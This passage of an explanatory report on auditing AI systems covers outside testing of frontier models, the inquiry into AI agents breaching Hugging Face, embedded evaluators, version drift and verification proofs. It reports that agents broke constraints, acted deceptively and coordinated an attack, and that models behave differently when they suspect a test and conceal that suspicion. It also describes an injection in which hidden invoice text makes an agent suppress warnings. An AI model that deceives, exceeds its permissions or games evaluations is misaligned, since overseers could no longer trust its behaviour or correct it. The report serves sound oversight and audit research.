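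The link between audit and response is clearer here than for Gender Shades, because Instacart itself cited the reaction to the tests. But Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that retailers and food brands can still test different discounts on different customers. The volunteers had seen something similar in September at one Safeway, where everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99 but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the discount looked bigger to some shoppers than to others. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for more information, saying its disclosures about algorithmic pricing were hard to find.

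### Coordinated reporting for general-purpose models

Instacart could end its price tests on its own, but a flaw in a general-purpose model can affect many companies' products. At an October 2024 workshop, according to Stanford HAI, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said he had set rules to follow when he tested ordinary software for weaknesses, but none for AI. He has made models reveal personal information from their training data. When he found such a flaw, he posted a paper online, and it was unclear whom else he should warn.

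In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a standard form and a shared centre that would give such researchers a procedure for reporting failures. On the form, the researcher would state which system and version failed, how to reproduce the failure, which policy or reasonable expectation it breaks, and whom it could harm. Each developer would also run a programme to receive reports about security and other problems, such as bias and dangerous advice, and would protect researchers who follow the programme's rules from legal action.

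Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase makes a chatbot give out people's home addresses. Under current practice, she might tell the chatbot's developer and wait. Under the proposal, the centre would also alert developers of similar models and the companies that use them for customer service, before she published the phrase.

People at the workshop disagreed about how far software security methods would apply to AI. Casey Ellis, who founded the vulnerability-reporting company Bugcrowd, thought finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in other software. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, thought it was harder, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and the cause of a bad answer is hard to trace. A report on a chatbot should therefore include how often the failure occurred, for example in 14 of 50 attempts, since a developer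 who tries once may not see it.

Developers and researchers will also disagree about whether some answers are flaws. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a related plan at the workshop that includes a process for settling such disputes. The plan also calls for developers to expand their model cards, so that researchers could compare a model's behaviour with what its developer had said about it.

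The proposal would help most with flaws that developers want to fix. A company could ignore a report if it disputes the findings or thinks the fix is too expensive, so researchers would still need the option of publishing. They have little reason to wait long if publishing would not help anyone misuse the system.

### Which findings lead to consequences

Birhane and colleagues found that audits that bring changes like these are fairly uncommon. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, drew on a survey of 152 people in the auditing field and ten interviews. The researchers recommended laws requiring companies to disclose the main findings of audits, and standard ways to report harm and respond to it. The survey and interviews are good evidence of what auditors think stands in their way, but they cannot show how often companies act on a finding.

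*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines 40 cases in which organisations abandoned a system because of actual or possible harm. The campaigns against these systems tended to go through the same stages. Someone discovered the problem and worked out its cause, publicised it, and argued with the organisation until it made a decision. Campaigners often had to repeat stages. Because the study covers only abandoned systems, it cannot show whether failed campaigns followed the same course.

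These cases suggest that companies may be more likely to act on a finding that is easy to understand, hard to dispute and easy to fix. Anyone could understand the Gender Shades and Instacart results from a single table or a pair of screenshots, and the companies could respond easily, by retraining a classifier or switching off an experiment. The mortgage lenders could point to missing data, and any remedy would have affected whom they lent to. Northpointe could answer ProPublica with a different definition of fairness. The pattern is only a hypothesis, because it rests on a few prominent cases, but it would explain why a large harm can bring a weaker response than a small one that is easy to see.

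It also gives companies a reason to fix only the visible part of a problem. An auditor can reduce that incentive with a second test that covers tasks and groups the first one left out. A second test of face analysis would check age and face matching as well as gender, and a second test of Instacart would compare advertised discounts as well as prices.

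## Outside testing of general-purpose AI models before release

Consumer groups could test Instacart's prices because anyone can open the app, but outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access. Governments and non-profits now regularly test models this way, under terms that the developers help to write.

### Why these models are harder to audit

An auditor of a hiring tool can start by counting whom it selects, but a general-purpose model has no single decision to count. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and work unattended on a company's network, and no set of tests covers all of that. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour; theft of the model or of users' data; and social effects, such as addiction to chatbots. Each group needs different expertise.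 In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team because it cannot audit a role it does not understand.

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A serious finding at that point threatens a launch the company has already prepared. Apollo also argues that testing at that stage comes too late for some of the worst risks, because a company's own staff may use a model for months before the public does. Such tests also miss the company's procedures, such as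 whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and what staff do after a warning. Apollo is working towards becoming an evaluator based inside AI companies, so it would gain if developers accepted this argument.

Brundage and colleagues found that access to non-public information usually depends on a one-off contract that the public rarely sees. They also found that the developer can substantially influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

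### A month with four companies' internal models

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done conventional pre-release tests, including an evaluation and risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released in November 2025 (METR, 2025). It also announced a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public report on the industry.

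The first attempt ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. They gave METR access to their internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited text a model produces while it works through a problem. METR wanted to know how likely AI agents inside these companies were to act against their developers' wishes. It found that on hard tasks the agents often broke their constraints and acted deceptively. METR published its report in May and stated in it that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text.

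This design addresses two of Apollo's complaints, since METR saw models before their release and looked at how companies used them. But METR did not tie the work to a launch, so no particular model's release depended on it. The work's influence came from publication and the companies' willingness to listen.

Outside reviews sometimes change what a company tells the public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that dealt with AI automating research. It then issued an updated review that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The result was modest, but readers could compare the two versions of the review to see what had changed.

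### Voluntary access for governments

On May 5, 2026, the Trump administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards institute NIST, early access to their new models. The agreements are voluntary, according to the consultancy EY. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for the government to review the most advanced models before release.

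The order sets a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The trade publication PPC Land cites a consultant who says that Trump delayed signing that draft after industry objected. METR spent about 30 days testing in its pilot, so the period is long enough for serious work if reviewers have staff and access ready on the first day, but it leaves little time to repeat tests or check fixes.

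The framework's other terms are secret. In a letter dated September 9, which the advocacy group ARI (2026) published, a coalition asked Trump to release the framework and develop it openly. The signatories came from the left and the right, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). They object that if a model reaches the public after a government review, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers found it safe, found problems and had them fixed, or ran out of time.

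Semafor also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. British officials could not require it to do so. On the same day, Anthropic said it would give "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had just investigated OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

That investigation followed the breach of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so a test of finished products would have missed it. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,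 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, so readers can judge how independent the work was.

On July 29, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the order of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for inquiries of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out three of METR's proposed topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's response, so the inquiry could not determine whether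 OpenAI should have prevented the incident.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back after they questioned the data in their first report, and again after they noted gaps in their second. For the first two visits, they had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, using a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board on which the agents coordinated.

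The investigators checked the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each to an agent in their files. From this they estimated that the agents in the files accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they interviewed nine of its researchers and could ask for more data.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from testing explanations by changing the agents' instructions and running them again.

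Many records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. This was far more than three people could read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The team saw no clear case of it lying but was not confident it would have noticed one. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

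OpenAI used its right to redact the public version of the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, so the team paraphrased others. The company also removed some context about how the prototype was trained and used. METR says it knew of no other important cuts and stands by its conclusions.

METR also admits in a footnote that its dependence on good relations with AI companies affected some of its decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators after an accident. Few auditors would admit this in print, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust. The pressure would remain even if both sides behaved better, because investigators who need an invitation have to consider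 how their report will affect future invitations.

The inquiry was still the only outside investigation of the incident, as Goyal and colleagues point out, and no law required it. California's reporting rule for AI developers did not apply because it defines a critical incident too narrowly. METR considers the inquiry an excellent precedent for bringing outsiders in early. It is a good precedent for access to evidence, since OpenAI answered two rounds of criticism with more data, but a poor one for scope, because the company under investigation helped decide which questions the inquiry would cover.

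### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

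Chiodo told Krywko that this was "extremely naive". He thought auditors needed access to people above all, since a million documents are useless to someone who does not know where to look. But he also worried that auditors who have a desk and a badge and go to staff drinks on Fridays would find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

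Chiodo's two worries conflict, because auditors learn most by talking to staff every day, but this also leads them to see things as the staff do. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers with more than 100 signatories, offers a partial solution. It asks companies to host several evaluation organisations instead of one, and to let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees. Evaluators who have grown too comfortable are easier to spot if a second team has looked at the same evidence. The letter also asks that evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.

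Anthropic announced its first such partner, Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Accenture is a consultancy that helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anyone applying the letter's conditions would want to know how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

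The six METR employees followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's own standard for independence was that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A week after the announcement, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

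On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. METR says Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had seen it.

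Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything or block publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes after its comments.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | The company's power over the text | What the company removed |
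|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Approval of what METR disclosed | Nothing important, except where the report says so |
| Hugging Face inquiry | About 1,300 records, the agents' messages, interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Some detail on the prototype and most word-for-word reasoning |
| Review of Anthropic's August Risk Report | The internal version of that report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
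| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Internal data and documents | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The reviewers with the weakest formal rights published everything they wrote, probably because they had seen only a single document, whereas the November team had seen commercial secrets. Deeper access gives an evaluator better grounds for a conclusion, but outsiders then have to take more of that conclusion on trust.

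Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is plausible and falls within the "proprietary" category in Amodei's proposal. Anthropic's explanation also supports Edwards's prediction that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The evaluators had won the right to tell readers how much was missing, and METR used it to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

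Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but would not give the committee either the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee could question the company, as Bovens's account of accountability requires, but it lacked the information it needed to judge the answer.

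### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues had proposed in January that, in such cases, auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. A parliamentary committee could also receive the full version in confidence. Outsiders would then rely on people who had read all the evidence and did not work for the company.

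Their paper also offers a scale for stating how much confidence an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for all developers of frontier models |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
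| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems and decision-making | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A label of this kind would have helped readers of the Hugging Face report. Its authors checked how complete their data were, but relied on OpenAI's word that the records were unredacted, and OpenAI had limited what they could examine. A good AAL-1 audit can be honest and useful without ruling out that the company hid something.

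The scale measures how far auditors have to trust the company, not how safe the company is. A careless developer could undergo an AAL-2 audit that documents its carelessness. A company could also advertise its level as a safety rating, much as HireVue overstated the findings of its audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain if developers adopt the scheme. They are also among the few people who have tried to do this work. They judge the top two levels to be out of reach for now, which suggests they are not overselling the scheme.

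### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia jointly committed to embedded evaluation on September 29, 2026, when Trump met technology executives at the White House and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems.

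Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

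The accord does not define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also sets no qualifications for evaluators and no rules on conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm to review controls that the firm had helped design, agreeing on a narrow scope and publishing a favourable report. Another could keep it by opening its offices to several critical teams for a year. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications. But eleven days before the signing, the AI Evaluator Forum had asked for rules on ownership, other business and payment, and the companies could have copied them into the accord in a few lines.

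### When a model suspects a test

A system may behave differently because someone is testing it. Auditors of hiring tools seldom had to consider this problem, but an evaluator of general-purpose models would face it even with every right in the forum's letter. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models requests about hiring and lending and asked what the requests were for, the models usually identified them as tests of bias.

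In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko. When the user seemed to work for an AI company, though, answers tended to be more cautious and reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. The reasoning of newer models no longer showed this, so an evaluator who checks it for signs of suspicion may wrongly conclude that there was none.

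A clean test result establishes less if the model suspected it was being tested, even though suspicion does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the tests resemble real use, a true failure rate above about 0.3 percent is unlikely. But if the model voiced suspicion in 960 of the tests, only 40 remain in which it showed no sign of suspicion. A model that fails 7 percent of the time when it suspects nothing would still pass all 40 about once in 20 attempts. The model may also have been suspicious in some of those 40 without saying so.

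Chiodo's answer is to sample how models behave when they do not detect that they are being observed, for example in ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this cannot reveal a new problem before it happens. Before anyone outside the company has used a model, the only ordinary use to sample is by the company's own staff, which gives evaluators another reason to want access to it. An evaluator limited to staged tests can at least report how often the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether its behaviour differed in those cases. The evaluator should then conclude only that the model behaved well in tests that it may have recognised as tests.

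## How long an audit result stays valid

Even when a model does not recognise a test, the result describes only the version tested on that date. A company usually knows when software it runs itself changes, but when it buys access to a language model, it sends requests to a name, such as GPT-4.1, and the provider decides which version handles them.

An audit result can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because the provider can change the product's behaviour by other means, such as editing its standing instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that three times in 2025, users of X received answers from a version of the chatbot Grok that was running under altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third.

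### Thirteen months of the same test

Facchini asked language models to act as venture capitalists. Each model read a pitch for a language-learning tool and decided whether to invest and how much. As in other paired tests, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Each model judged each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times.

The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. The second, a year later, covered the one model still available under its old name, the four providers' newer models, and Claude Fable 5.1. Five weeks later, Facchini tested six models on six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 requests.

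| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice the provider's policy promises | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available in October 2026; shutdown set for January 14, 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on June 1, 2026 | None | 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on May 31, 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Withdrawn from the access route used in the test on May 14, 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Not recorded |

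Every model favoured founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua over founders from Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. This preference appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch and was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last round.

The size of the preference was less stable. GPT-4.1 offered elite graduates an average of €16,950 more in 2025 (0.47 standard deviations) and €12,966 more in 2026 (0.37 standard deviations). An advantage for French names over white American ones, worth 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, disappeared in 2026. Chance alone would produce a change this large in the overall pattern about once in 200 tries. But none of the nine individual effects changed significantly under the strictest test, which accounted for the small number of names, so it is unclear which of them really changed.

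In DeepSeek's newer model, the preference for elite graduates shifted mostly from how much money they received to how often they were funded. The older model funded them 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. The newer one funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

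A 2025 certification that these models favour elite graduates would still be correct, but any figure it gave for the size of the gap would now be wrong. Facchini therefore recommends testing a provider's successive models as a group. A group result could establish the direction of a bias, but it would be little use for checking a numerical limit, because the gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations across the 16 runs.

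### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result goes out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example its safety filters, default settings or hardware. Anthropic did this on July 1, 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new filter. In product drift, the provider removes the model or serves a different model under its name. Since October 8, 2026, customers who request Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google have received answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed this in its changelog but not in the responses.

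The providers' stated notice periods run from zero to six months, so none would cover a full year between audits. None of the contracts that Facchini read guarantees a stable model. The notice periods are in documentation that the provider can edit. OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice their policies promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason.

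The study cannot show why GPT-4.1's results changed. There is no record of which model produced the 2025 responses, so it is unclear whether OpenAI changed the model or the way it ran. For the other three providers, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a year passing. Facchini also worked out most of the theory after seeing the first two rounds.

Ordinary variation can also make a change in audit results hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same model name, a larger change than GPT-4.1's over a year. Facchini repeated each run only once and could not tell whether Anthropic had changed something or the model normally varies that much. GPT-4.1's preference barely changed over the same five weeks, so chance is a less likely explanation for its change over the year.

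### Annual, triggered and continuous checks

| Approach | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | One full audit a year | Changes between audits |
| New audit after a change | A full audit for each change that counts | Changes that nobody announces or that the rules exempt |
| Continuous monitoring | From cents to hundreds of dollars a year to detect changes in one model | Whether a change made the system less fair |

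New York City's hiring-tool law lets employers rely on an audit for up to a year, but three of Facchini's four original models were gone within nine months. Annual audits make more sense for things that change slowly, and Brundage and colleagues suggest them for a company's governance and safety culture.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends new assessments at planned intervals and after important changes. Its triggers include retraining, a new use of the system, a failure, and the discovery of a new kind of attack. The EU's AI Act is narrower. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

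A developer can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning its retraining in advance. American medical-device rules have a similar exemption, with a useful condition. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Retraining then needs no new application if it follows the plan and meets acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. In effect, the company agrees to a small audit in which it checks each new version against those criteria.

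Under DO-330, a standard for the software tools used to build aircraft systems, approval lapses after a relevant change unless the company shows that it still holds (*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to work in a similar way, with each report listing the conditions on which its conclusions depend. They concede that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count.

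All these rules depend on someone noticing the change. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to do so:

1. A program sends the model the letter "x" and asks for one token in return. It also requests the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which measure how likely the model was to produce each one.
2. It repeats the request, because these values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, and averages them for each token.
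3. It compares the averages from two periods. With n tokens, and averages a and b for each, the difference is S = (1/n) × Σ|a − b|.
4. It shuffles the responses from both periods into random groups many times. If a random split rarely gives a difference as large as S, the model or the way it runs has probably changed.

A new method of checking whether a model has changed costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, with one request an hour, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. It was also better at telling 290 slightly altered models from the originals. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services for more than four months. The changes they found included nine among the 14 services run by Fireworks and 11 among the 71 run by Chutes.

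*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that only 23 percent of the reachable services on one large marketplace return log probabilities. Its method for detecting changes to a model needs only the model's ordinary answers. The method uses prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model, and it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

Neither method shows whether a change matters. A new graphics chip and a new bias against women could set off the same alarm. An auditor who ran a fresh test every hour at the usual 5 percent threshold would also get about one false alarm a day. With a stricter threshold, though, auditors can use cheap monitoring to decide when to run an expensive fairness audit.

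### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

The simplest safeguard is a version record. The customer requests a fixed version of the model, where the provider offers one, and stores the model name returned with each response. Auditors should keep similar records of their own work. Facchini had saved the exact prompts from 2025 and could rule out a change in wording as the cause of the new results. The model name alone is weak evidence, though, because Claude's results changed while the name in its responses stayed the same.

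A digital signature on a log entry shows who signed it and whether it was edited later, but the entry may have been false from the start. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

Auditors can also make repeated spot checks. If the model's weights are public, auditors can run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the provider's, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. A dishonest provider might recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model, or mix answers from two models, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out. Zhu and colleagues designed their questions to avoid recognisable patterns. With a closed model, the auditor has no genuine copy and can only compare new answers with old ones.

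### What cryptographic proofs can establish

Cryptography offers a stronger link between the audit and the product. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an insurer could use it for a model that decides claims. The insurer publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the model. The auditor tests that model. Afterwards, the insurer sends each customer a zero-knowledge proof that the same model produced the decision from the customer's data. The proof reveals nothing else about the model.

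To make such a proof, the company rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations. It then shows that it knows values for every intermediate step that satisfy all the equations. The checker sets random challenges that a company without those values would almost certainly fail. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a valid proof certifies only what the equations cover. If the equations leave out a filter that runs after the model, the company can change that filter without invalidating the proof.

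A proof that the insurer used the audited model also doesn't show that the model is fair. Evidence of fairness still has to come from the audit, and Luck and colleagues found that a model can pass on test data its maker saw in advance and fail on fresh data. Some proofs address fairness directly. *FairZK* (2025) proved a fairness measure for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds without revealing its weights. It calculates the measure from the weights and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't measure the gap in selection rates among a particular employer's applicants.

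Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes much longer. According to Xia and colleagues, the system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. The company Attestable reports about 0.02 seconds per token for a 31-billion-parameter model on a newer chip. The settings differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Sable* (2026) cut the time per parameter and token by a factor of 40 to 64 compared with zkLLM, partly through newer hardware, but its proofs do not yet hide the model.

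A provider can reduce proving time further by proving only a random sample of the calculation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds this way, but with a weaker guarantee for each answer. Repeated checks partly make up for this. If each check had a 10 percent chance of exposing a swapped model, 50 independent checks would have a 99.5 percent chance of exposing it.

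Song's system also relies on sampling. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the words, in every response and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, would affect almost the whole calculation. Lowering the limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. One proof for a model with about 600 million parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, even with fewer samples than the default.

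A lender with a small scoring model could feasibly produce a proof for each new version. For a busy chatbot, occasional proofs are more realistic than one for every answer. Special chips that certify which code they ran are much faster, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

### Independent auditors who rely on the company's records

Without such a proof, an auditor who has no ties to the company may still depend on it for every record. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes an audit protocol for AI agents that accounts for this dependence. The protocol grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a company that wants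 an undeserved pass needs only one weak point.

| Evidence grade | Where the records come from | Tampering that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Any |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the operator or provider |
| 2 | Signed logs, with an outside witness to reveal later changes | Entries the provider invented before signing |
| 3 | Hardware that certifies which code ran, or cryptographic proofs | A breach of that hardware |

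Ghanem and Al-Bander use the example of an agent that checks a company's invoices. A regulator appoints the auditor, who uses AI tools from a different vendor but reads the provider's ordinary logs. In their model, the auditor catches every duplicate invoice the agent missed, 86 percent of cases in which hidden text in a supplier's note made the agent suppress a warning, and no cases in which an operator rewrote the log afterwards. The audit gets a grade of 1 despite the regulator's involvement.

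These percentages follow from assumed values, not from tests of real audits. The zero comes from assuming that an auditor cannot detect changes to an ordinary log. This is slightly too strict, since an auditor could compare the log with bank statements or the suppliers' copies of invoices.

By these standards, the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach would score at most 1 for evidence because its records came from OpenAI. It would also lose marks because the investigators used an OpenAI model to read them. Even genuine records can mislead if some are missing, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want each record to include a statement of what it covers and leaves out. Auditors can also test for gaps with a random sample, as the investigators did in that inquiry, without any new technology.

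## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

An auditor with complete and genuine records may still be lenient towards the company paying for the audit. Other industries have had this problem for decades, and researchers have tested some of the remedies.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, for subjects as different as toys, clinical trials and company accounts. They describe each scheme by five features:

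- Target and scope: which products or organisations auditors examine, and what they look for.
- Independence: who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors have to rotate between clients.
- Privileges: what the auditor may see, and what protects the auditor from retaliation.
- Professional standards: which qualifications and methods the auditor needs.
- Action after the audit: who has to publish the findings or respond to them.

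Ten of the 13 audit schemes are third-party schemes. In six of these, the audited company picks and pays the auditor. All six require accreditation, meaning a recognised body has checked the auditor's competence, but only two require rotation of auditors. Public agencies carry out the audits in the other four third-party schemes. Every scheme gives auditors some confidential information, which outside auditors of AI often lack.

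The five features bring out the differences between two audits of AI products, one that the company commissioned and one that it did not.

| Feature | ORCAA's audit of HireVue | Gender Shades |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | One use of one product | Three companies' gender classifiers, which the researchers chose |
| Independence | HireVue commissioned the audit | No company commissioned the audit |
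| Privileges | Interviews with staff and a client, and company documents | The same access as any customer |
| Professional standards | No agreed standard; ORCAA's own method | No agreed standard; the researchers' own photo set |
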